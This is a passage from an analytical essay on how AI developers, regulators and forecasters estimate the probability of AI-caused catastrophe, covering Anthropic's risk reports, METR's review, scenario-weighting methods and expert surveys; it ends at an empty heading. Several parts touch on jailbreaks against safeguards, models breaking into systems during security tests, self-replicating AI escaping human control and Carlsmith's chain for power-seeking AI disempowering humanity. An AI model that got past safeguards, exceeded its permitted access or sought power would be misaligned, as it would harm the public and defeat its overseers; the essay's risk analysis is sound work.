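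But the steps probably aren't independent. Mowshowitz argues that a group would be much more likely to try if it expected to succeed. If success were easy, there would then also be many attempts, which again makes both extremes more likely.

He also questions the 1–10% chance that a group tries, because Anthropic says that attempts are probably under way. In February, the company cited credible evidence of secret chemical and biological weapons programmes. If one such programme is already trying to make a novel weapon of this kind, the first step is certain for that group, and the remaining steps give a probability of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The upper figure is the same as for ten groups that might or might not try. A secret programme may have more limited aims than a weapon worse than Covid, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's figure is too low. But the estimate depends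 heavily on whether any programme is trying to make such a weapon, which only intelligence agencies are likely to know.

As Mowshowitz presents it, the chain also has no separate term for AI, and he asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much AI helps. If the figures describe a world without AI's help, they are a base rate, and Anthropic would need to multiply them by the proportional increase that AI causes to find the added risk. An increase of 50% would add between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 100 per decade. If the figures already include help from every developer's AI, they cover both attacks that AI made possible and attacks that would have happened anyway. Either way, they don't measure the share of the risk that comes from Anthropic's own models.

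Anthropic's numbers are hard to connect to its risk rating. It says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as Covid. If the harm were ten times as great, the expected damage would be twice that of the 1% example at the top of Anthropic's range, roughly 0.2% a year, and one two-hundredth of it at the bottom. Anthropic rates the risk from its own models as "low, but with substantial uncertainty". This could be correct across the whole range if those models contribute very little, but readers can't check that without a number for the contribution.

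For known types of weapon, Anthropic is much better placed to estimate how often a working jailbreak is available. This matters because an attacker without expertise would need the model's help for weeks or months. The company had predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work on almost any dangerous question would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. In February, it reported that it knew of none in at least six months, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers found privately. The prediction is specific enough for later evidence to contradict it, and it concerns safeguards that Anthropic operates itself. However, the company acknowledges that it may not hear about jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves.

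Anthropic's tests of what a model can do are harder to use. On a set of questions about creative biology, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with doctorates. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational tasks. Yet experts who questioned it over two days found that it sped up their work but didn't consistently produce new ideas, and Anthropic concluded that it could not yet help a well-resourced team to make a novel weapon. That conclusion may well have been right, but the company admitted that it had not developed detailed accounts of which kinds of help would matter most. Without them, nobody can convert a test score into a change in the probability of success.

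### Automated research and METR's review

Anthropic hasn't given even a wide numerical range for automated research. It says in the August report that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", but it considers very large effects at least plausible once AI can do nearly all the work of advancing important technologies, including AI.

Anthropic can measure how close its models are to that point. In one test, a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff solved in their own work. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. But even a perfect forecast of when a model will reach 85% would not predict what happens afterwards, which depends on how rivals and governments react and whether anyone can control the resulting systems.

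The February argument for a "very low" rating relied on the models being far from fully automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged this argument inadequate, partly because it ignored how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The reviewers had access to some unpublished material.

METR also criticised a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. When Anthropic summarised the results, it counted one missing answer as a "no", which METR called a significant issue. A single answer can matter in a small survey. In a sample of 20 people, for example, it is worth five percentage points. METR recommended a larger sample, more finely graded answers and a different framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

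METR criticized Anthropic's argument for the "very low" rating, but the rating could still be correct. Readers can't see most of the evidence themselves, though, so the rating is only as informative as the reasoning behind it. METR's reviewers could identify a missing scenario and a miscounted answer because Anthropic had explained its reasoning in some detail, which they couldn't have done if it had published only a percentage.

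### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have organised their safety policies around what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

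Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. Under both frameworks, the company applies or strengthens safeguards when a model reaches a level.

OpenAI's levels are not comparable with Anthropic's ratings, because OpenAI's "High" describes a capability before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after them. A model with good filters could be High in biology under OpenAI's framework and low-risk under Anthropic's. Readers who see the two words side by side might therefore think that OpenAI's model is the more dangerous one.

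A developer can establish a capability level more easily than a probability of catastrophe, because the level depends mostly on tests of the developer's own model and doesn't require knowing how many attackers exist or how well hospitals would cope. But capability is only one of the things that determine a developer's own risk, and two firms that have reached the High level could differ greatly in how well their safeguards work. To compare their risks, an outsider would need both firms to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, using the same definitions and assumptions.

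## Shared scenarios and how firms' estimates could be combined

Firms are more likely to use the same definitions and assumptions if an outside body, such as a regulator or a scientific panel, writes them. That body could write scenarios for the whole industry, ask each firm to estimate its own risk in each scenario, and combine the answers. Each firm would then estimate only the part of the total that it knows best.

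The procedure has five steps:

1. The body defines the catastrophe and the period, so that every figure refers to the same event.
2. It writes scenarios about attackers, governments and defences, and chooses them so that exactly one will come true.
3. Each firm estimates its own risk in each scenario, as if that scenario were certain.
4. The body combines the firms' risks within each scenario.
5. It gives each scenario a weight, multiplies each scenario's risk by its weight, and adds the results.

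If the firms' risks are independent within each scenario, the formula is:

Total risk = Σₛ wₛ × [1 − (1 − r₁ₛ) × (1 − r₂ₛ) × … × (1 − rₙₛ)]

Here wₛ is the weight of scenario s, r₁ₛ is the first firm's own risk in that scenario, and n is the number of firms. The weights add up to 1. The formula again applies the law of total probability, but the body now supplies P(s) and calculates P(catastrophe | s) from the firms' reports.

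### Three firms and two scenarios

In scenario 1, few groups want to cause mass harm, governments require safety tests, and organisations repair security flaws quickly. In scenario 2, there are many such groups, no government requires tests, and repairs are slow. Three firms report their own risks over the same period (all of these figures are invented):

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
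| Firm A | 0.1% | 1% |
| Firm B | 0.2% | 2% |
| Firm C | 0.2% | 5% |
| At least one catastrophe, if the risks are independent | 0.50% | 7.83% |
| At least one catastrophe, if the risks overlap completely | 0.2% | 5% |

If scenario 1 has a weight of 0.7 and scenario 2 a weight of 0.3, and the risks are independent within each scenario, the total is 0.7 × 0.50% + 0.3 × 7.83% = 2.7%. Scenario 2 contributes almost nine-tenths of this total, although it is less likely. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total from the same reports is 1.2%.

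If the risks overlap completely, so that the less risky firms cause a catastrophe only when the riskiest one does, the total with the original weights is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.6%. If no two firms' catastrophes ever coincide, the risks add up to 2.75%. Any other pattern of overlap gives a total between these two. In this example, the choice of weights therefore matters more than the overlap, though partly because Firm C accounts for so much of the risk.

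The body doesn't have to choose an extreme. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools for dependent risks, including the Bayesian network, a diagram of how each event changes the probability of others, and the copula, a function that describes how the risks are linked, separately from the size of each. Suppose, for example, that in scenario 2 there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a flaw that all three firms' models share. This would account for all of A's risk and part of B's and C's. If the rest of B's and C's risks were independent, the probability in scenario 2 would be 6.0% instead of 7.83%, and the total would be 2.1%.

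The scenarios account for some of the dependence between the firms' risks. All three firms are riskier in scenario 2 because the same attackers and poor defences affect them all. Once a scenario specifies how many attackers there are, the firms no longer share that uncertainty, so it is more reasonable to treat their remaining risks as independent.

A scenario also has to specify which models the attackers use. Otherwise, each of three firms might assume that the same twenty groups will use its model and calculate a risk of 0.40%. Combining these figures as independent risks gives 1.2%, but if each group uses only one of the three models, and the models are equally helpful, the total risk is still 0.40%.

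The firms should report a figure for each scenario rather than an average based on their own weights. With the original weights, Firm B's average risk is 0.74%. If Firm C used weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it could report an average of 0.68% and appear safer than B, even though its risk is the same as B's in scenario 1 and 2.5 times as high in scenario 2.

Some developers might not take part. If a fourth developer had a risk of 0.5% in scenario 1 and 10% in scenario 2, including it would raise the total from 2.7% to 5.8%. With reports from only three firms, the body would therefore have only a minimum, unless it could estimate the missing developer's risk from outside the firm.

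### Common scenarios for banks

Banking regulators already make competing firms work from the same assumptions. Every year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes two scenarios, a baseline and a "severely adverse" one, using 28 variables over about three years. In the severely adverse scenario, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, share prices fall by about 58%, and house prices fall by 30%.

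The banks' projected losses can be added together. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, the 32 banks tested in 2026 would together lose nearly $708 billion in the hypothetical recession and still have enough capital to continue lending. Probabilities of catastrophe are harder to combine. If two banks each lose $10 billion, their combined loss is $20 billion whether or not the losses have the same cause, but if two catastrophes each have a 5% probability, the chance of at least one happening can be anywhere from 5% to 10%, depending on how much the risks overlap.

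The Federal Reserve gives neither scenario a probability and says neither is a forecast. The $708 billion is therefore a conditional estimate for the whole group of banks, and calculating their expected losses from it would require an estimate of how likely such a recession is. The regulator doesn't need that probability, because it uses the test to check that banks hold enough capital and to help set how much they must hold. An AI regulator could use scenarios in the same way. If it required every firm to keep its own risk in scenario 2 below 3%, Firm C would fail the test, however likely scenario 2 was.

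The banking scenarios would also be hard to weight. Unemployment will almost certainly not peak at exactly 10% in the third quarter of 2027 while the other 27 variables all follow their prescribed paths. To give the adverse scenario a useful weight, the regulator would have to treat it as representing all similar recessions and decide which ones count as similar. Adding detail to a scenario makes the firms' answers easier to compare, because the firms make fewer assumptions of their own, but it also makes it less clear what range of possible futures the scenario represents.

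### Common pathways for the climate

Climate researchers use shared scenarios on a larger scale. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe ways the world might develop and the greenhouse gases it would emit. Research groups run the same pathways through their own climate models. Carbon dioxide emissions double by 2100 in one pathway and triple by 2075 in another.

These scenarios don't normally come with probabilities either. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not estimate the likelihood of the pathways in its sixth assessment, and argues that it needed to do so to assess the risks properly. The panel did note that the likelihood of very high emissions "is considered low", but that description can't be used in a calculation without a numerical estimate.

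Without weights, people who use the scenarios have to choose their own. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) reports that studies mostly either pick a few scenarios of particular interest or treat them all equally. Weighting them equally is also a choice of weights, and in the example of the three firms it would raise the total from 2.7% to 4.2%. If the body then split scenario 2 into two similar versions and again weighted every scenario equally, the total would rise to 5.4% without any new information about the world.

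Climate researchers average several groups' estimates of the warming in one pathway and treat the spread as a sign of uncertainty, because the groups are all estimating the same quantity. This method would be wrong for firms' estimates of their own risks. Their average means little because those risks are different parts of a total. The method would be right if each firm estimated the risk from the whole industry in scenario 2. If three firms answered 3%, 8% and 20%, combining those answers as if they were separate risks would give 29%, which is higher than any firm's estimate.

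The banking and climate examples show that an outside body can get many organisations to work from the same assumptions. They support asking AI firms for conditional estimates, but neither example provides the weights needed to combine those estimates into a total.

### Accident frequencies for nuclear reactors

Nuclear safety analysis includes the missing probabilities. According to Touzet and colleagues, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply the probabilistic approach systematically. Analysts list events that could start an accident, trace the sequences that might follow, and assign frequencies and probabilities based on historical data, component tests and expert judgement. A full analysis has three levels, covering the frequency of reactor core damage, the chance that radioactive material escapes, and the effects on public health and the environment.

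Some of the starting events, such as earthquakes, are beyond the operator's control, and seismologists study them independently of any plant. Suppose they estimate that an earthquake of a certain strength hits the site once in 1,000 years, and the operator's engineers calculate a 1% chance that it would damage the core. Such earthquakes then add 1 in 100,000 per year to the estimated frequency of core damage. The analysts make the same calculation for other starting events and add up the results. The seismologists' frequency corresponds to a scenario weight, and the engineers' 1% corresponds to a firm's conditional estimate.

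This is the best precedent for dividing the work between a firm and outside experts, and it shows that an operator can calculate a total for its plant without being an expert on earthquakes. For AI, an intelligence agency might estimate the number of attackers, and each firm might estimate how often they would get past its safeguards. However, seismologists can learn from past earthquakes, and building a reactor doesn't make earthquakes more frequent, whereas the number of people who attempt an attack with AI may well depend on which models firms release.

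The nuclear calculation also applies to one plant at a time. To combine estimates for several plants, analysts would have to consider whether a single earthquake could damage more than one of them, much as one jailbreak could work on several firms' models.

### Common scales and divided roles

Two papers from 2025 propose parts of such a system for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues provide common scales for harm and likelihood. Their six levels of harm start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalent levels for economic, environmental and other harms.

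A scale like this makes differences between definitions easy to see. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries falls in the second level if the victims die, and the existential threats in Anthropic's definition fall in the sixth. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers two levels, because thousands of deaths fall in the third and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage fall in the fourth.

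Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into bands, most of which span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They use a standard table to convert each pair of harm and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. They suggest that regulators could require standard assessments of this kind to compare AI systems.

The bands reflect the uncertainty in the firms' estimates, but they leave out much of the information needed to combine them. In each scenario, all three firms in the example fall in the same band, so the bands don't show that Firm C is five times as risky as Firm A in scenario 2. From the bands alone, the body could say only that the total was between 1.1% and 10%, assuming independence and the original weights.

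The method also does not add probabilities across scenarios. When an assessor has examined several ways in which one feature of a system could cause harm, the summary reports the highest risk level among them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that mild scenarios could not dilute a severe one, which makes sense when the aim is to find the worst danger in a single system. But the highest level does not reflect how many dangers there are. If ten independent developers each had a 0.5% chance of causing 500 million deaths, each would score 8. The chance that at least one did so would be 4.9%, which scores 9, but the highest individual score would still be 8.

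Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal that is mainly about dividing responsibilities. In one possible arrangement, regulators require developers to model their risks in units of harm and probability, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before allowing a system to be deployed. Other dangerous industries work in a similar way, but Touzet and colleagues leave open who should set the standards for AI, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international body like those for aviation and nuclear power.

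Limiting each developer's risk does not by itself limit the total risk. If a regulator allowed each of ten independent developers a 1% risk, the total could reach 9.56%. To keep the total below 1%, the regulator would have to limit each of the ten to about 0.1%, and tighten that limit whenever another developer entered the market. A regulator that assesses one system at a time therefore also needs someone to combine the results.

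### Who sets the weights

The body would probably meet the most resistance over the weights, because they affect the total so much and no firm's test results can settle them. Even scenarios without weights draw objections. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records that one commenter called the proposed adverse scenario and its market shock overly severe and implausible. The regulator reduced some of the market shocks but generally kept the scenario as severe. If it had also published a probability for the scenario, critics could have disputed that too.

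One group could write the scenarios and another could assign the weights. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, assesses scenarios that come from the wider research community and stresses that it does not own them. For AI, researchers might write the scenarios, and the weights might come from a panel of forecasters or a government with access to secret intelligence. But forecasters can disagree enormously, as they did about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, and outsiders can't check a weight based on secret intelligence.

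The body could also let readers choose the weights. In the example, the total is 0.50% plus 0.073 percentage points for every percentage point of weight on scenario 2. Someone who gives that scenario a 10% chance gets 1.2%, and someone who gives it 30% gets 2.7%. Both can see that their totals differ because they disagree about how likely the scenario is, not about the firms. This would be useful even if nobody agreed on the weights, but it would give readers a formula for the total instead of a single number.

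A ranking may be easier to agree on than exact weights. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) describes the value of putting probabilities on scenarios as often questionable, and mentions ordering them by plausibility as a simple alternative. If everyone agreed only that scenario 1 was more likely than scenario 2, the total would lie between 0.50% and 4.2%. With the opposite ranking, it would lie between 4.2% and 7.83%.

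### Futures that no scenario covers

The formula works only if the scenarios cover everything that could happen, and the body writing them can't include developments that nobody has imagined. It can add a category for everything else, but it has to choose a weight and a level of risk for futures it hasn't described. If the unlisted futures had a 10% chance of occurring and carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the total in the example would rise from 2.7% to 4.4%. The firms couldn't help much in estimating the 20%, because they would have no stated conditions to assess.

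Climate scientists have had to change the range their scenarios cover because both extremes had become less useful. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of researchers who model climate policy, says that the highest emissions in the new set are lower than in earlier sets. On preliminary estimates, the lowest-emissions scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. AI has changed much faster than the energy system, so a body that set scenarios for AI might have to revise them every few months. Firms' reports that used different editions would then be hard to compare.

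Choosing which scenarios to include also requires judgement. AEI, an American think tank critical of the climate scenarios, quotes their designers' definition of a plausible scenario as one whose outcomes have a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". The designers call plausibility a subjective judgement. Leaving out a scenario because it seems implausible gives it a weight of zero. This can be a serious mistake when estimating catastrophic risk, since a scenario with a 2% chance of occurring and a 50% risk of catastrophe adds one percentage point to the total.

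### Errors that all the firms share

When firms make unrelated mistakes, some may overestimate their risk while others underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. Combining their reports doesn't cancel a mistake they all share. If Firm A's true risks were twice what it reported and the other two firms' reports were accurate, the total in the example would rise from 2.7% to 3.0%. If all three firms' risks were twice what they reported, it would rise to 5.3%.

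AI companies risk making the same mistakes because they use similar methods to train and test similar models. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins during security tests only after OpenAI announced a similar case. Before then, both companies might have reported a low risk from such tests for the same bad reason, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that current methods tend to examine one system at a time. They think the most crucial improvement in measuring uncertainty would be a way to identify and model correlated failures across several AI systems. Until there is a way to do this, the body could test all the firms' models itself, or ask evaluators with different methods to do so. This would reduce the firms' shared errors, but any error in the body's own methods would affect every result.

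### When a firm changes the odds

Firms can also change how likely the scenarios are. Suppose Firm A's release of a new model would speed up the whole industry and raise the chance of scenario 2 from 30% to 40%. The total would rise from 2.7% to 3.4%, even if A's own risk in each scenario stayed the same. A's report does not include this increase of 0.73 percentage points, which is about twice A's own average risk of 0.37%.

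*The Scenario Culture* notes that decision makers sometimes have some control over how a scenario develops, so their actions affect its probability. The body could therefore calculate the total twice, with one set of weights if A releases the model and another if it doesn't. It would then have to predict how rivals and governments would react, as A would have to do to estimate its own uplift. It could instead limit the scenarios to matters that no single firm can influence much, but this would leave out races between developers, which may be one of the main sources of risk.

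Publishing the total could also change the weights. *The Scenario Culture* suggests that governments' involvement in the IPCC makes the likelihood of each climate scenario depend on its consequences, presumably because governments try to avoid the worst ones. If a high estimate for AI led governments to require safety tests, the world might move from scenario 2 towards scenario 1. An estimate that was right when the body published it could then be too high a year later.

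### Secret and self-serving reports

A firm that wants to look safe can understate its risk, and honest reports from the other firms can't correct the total. If Firm C reported 1% for scenario 2 instead of 5%, the total would fall from 2.7% to 1.5%. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that bad incentives could seriously degrade assessments, and that restricted access to a company's systems limits what assessors can find out.

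The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates banks' risk itself, using their data and models that it has developed or selected, so a bank can't make its result look better by choosing an optimistic model. An AI regulator could likewise collect test results, records of misuse and descriptions of safeguards, and estimate every firm's risk by the same method. But a bank's loans and past losses are much easier to record in a standard form than evidence that an AI model has no dangerous hidden tendencies. Somebody would also have to audit the data, because a firm could still leave out an unfavourable test.

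A regulator that uses its own models has to explain them. One commenter told the Federal Reserve that they couldn't reproduce several of its scenario figures from the published documentation. The Federal Reserve invited public comment on the models behind its stress test in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Full publication would be riskier for AI, since a detailed account of how attackers might get past a firm's safeguards could help them do it. A body that combines AI firms' estimates might have to publish its method and results but show the most sensitive evidence only to auditors.

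It is also harder to keep each firm's figures secret when there are only a few firms. If the body published only the combined 7.83% for scenario 2 and said that it had assumed independence, Firm A could use its own 1% to work out that the other two had a joint risk of 6.9%. If there were only two firms, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Rounding the total would hide more about each firm's figure, but would also make the total less useful to everyone else.

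Finally, the body would need the power to demand the figures. The law requires large banks to take part in the Federal Reserve's tests. SB 53 does not require developers to report numbers, let alone numbers for a common set of scenarios. A voluntary scheme would probably attract the firms that expected to compare well, and the developers whose figures were most needed would be the most likely to stay out.

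## Whether anyone can put a probability on an unprecedented catastrophe

Other organizations have some of the information about the total probability that Firm A lacks. A rival knows how often its own monitors raise an alarm, and an intelligence agency may know how many groups are trying to make a weapon. There are also things nobody knows, such as whether people could keep control of an AI system far more capable than any that exists today.

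Sharing information helps with only the first kind of ignorance. Seeing all of a rival's internal records would narrow A's estimate of that rival's risk, but it wouldn't settle questions that the rival itself can't answer.

The claim that no single firm can estimate the total probability of AI catastrophe relies on the first kind of ignorance. If the second kind is severe enough, a regulator, a panel of experts or all the firms together couldn't estimate it either.

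### Frequencies, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue for that stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify the figure to the people affected. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

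One way to estimate a probability is to use past frequencies. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

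A good theory can make up for missing frequency data. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on loss of control.

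That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

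This second argument is weaker than it looks, because its numbers are so large only because the two forecasters give identical answers to 99% of the questions. A test of only unlikely events would work much faster. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events should expect five to happen, and if the 1% is right, there is only a 0.7% chance that none will. Such a test would therefore reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks, provided there were enough rare events to ask about. But a forecaster who passed it on bankruptcies and earthquakes might still be wrong about AI, so the objection about elections still applies.

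Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors about AI are overestimates, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so they don't object to a developer estimating the total probability for its own use.

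### Four months of argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

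The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook on danger as well as evidence about AI.

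The two groups were not neutral samples. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters also dropped out.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. That is likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

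Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in forecasts puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were seeking to confirm what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events might soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

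### Why evidence may not bring people together

Even perfect reasoners could keep disagreeing under another explanation, which starts from Bayes' rule. The rule is to multiply one's odds on a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a pessimist assigns a 20% probability to the hypothesis that AI development is heading for catastrophe, and an optimist assigns it 1%. A year without catastrophe is certain if the hypothesis is false, but it might still be 99% likely if the hypothesis is true, since the catastrophe may be decades away. After ten such years, the pessimist's estimate has fallen to 18.4% and the optimist's to 0.9%, so they are still about 20-fold apart.

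The same two people would soon agree about an asteroid. If each telescope sighting were 100 times as likely for an asteroid on a collision course as for one on a safe course, two sightings would raise their estimated probabilities of a collision from 20% and 1% to 99.96% and 99%. This works even though they have never seen such a collision, because they accept the same physics and so agree on how much each sighting should change their estimates.

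People who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about how AI would cause harm, so the same news can push them in opposite directions. When a model finds thousands of security flaws, pessimists worry that attackers will exploit them, while optimists think the flaws can now be fixed.

Researchers can gather evidence beyond the number of years that pass without a catastrophe. They can study how training shapes a model's goals, how well monitoring works and how governments respond to accidents. Such studies can help resolve the disagreement where the two sides expect different results. The two sides could agree beforehand on a warning sign, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on how much each would change its estimate if that happened.

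In a 2023 follow-up project, the tournament's organisers looked for such signs by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best signs they found was whether an outside evaluator would judge, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves and survive without human help. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides could therefore name evidence that would bring them closer, but very little of it was due by 2030.

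### Newer panels

Expert surveys have since become larger and their questions more specific. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his essay, where he defends forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects because people can check them.

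In May and June 2026, the organisers did ask the panel about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes one, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
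|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (equal to the best humans, or better, at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional and cover the whole world, and combining them into a total would again require weighting each scenario by its probability. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so their answers depended far more on which event they were asked about than on the pace of progress.

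Another survey seems much more alarming. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

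Much of the difference from the 1% in the table comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the global collapse of democracy. They also reported means rather than medians. If nine people say 1% and a tenth person says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%.

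A reader also can't combine the 18 figures into a total, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under two of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030, but overlapping risks are not independent. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

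### Totals from executives, and one with its working shown

Heads of AI companies also give total probabilities. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and that Elon Musk, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's, has put it at around 20%. Both are willing to give a number in interviews, though their companies' risk reports don't contain one.

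Their inside knowledge had no obvious effect on their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who no longer works for an AI company, gave 10–20%, almost the same range as Amodei. Hinton added that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". None of the three estimates comes with a calculation, so nobody can check the assumptions behind it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a total in 2021 that readers could take apart. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his six probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

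| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
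| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't need any firm's confidential data, which would have helped with only some of the steps. If secret test results had persuaded him to raise the third step from 40% to 60%, the total would have risen to 7.7%. His estimate covers every developer but only one type of threat, since it leaves out people who misuse AI that obeys them.

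A chain like this can make a guess look more precise than it is. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could be confident that their judgement on such questions is accurate to within ten points.

Long chains of steps can also produce low totals almost automatically. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to 2.8%, even though every step is likely. The usual mistake is to judge each step from today's point of view rather than assuming the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, people would have learned that their defences were poor, so the next step should seem more likely than it does now.

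A subtler error is to multiply the steps' average probabilities when the same unknown affects every step. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, with no way to tell which. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 1.6% chance that all six happen. That is correct if the steps are unrelated. But if a single fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, makes all six probabilities high or all six low, the chance is the average of 26% and almost zero, which is 13%. The person making the estimate would give each step 50% in both cases.

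### What a good forecasting record shows

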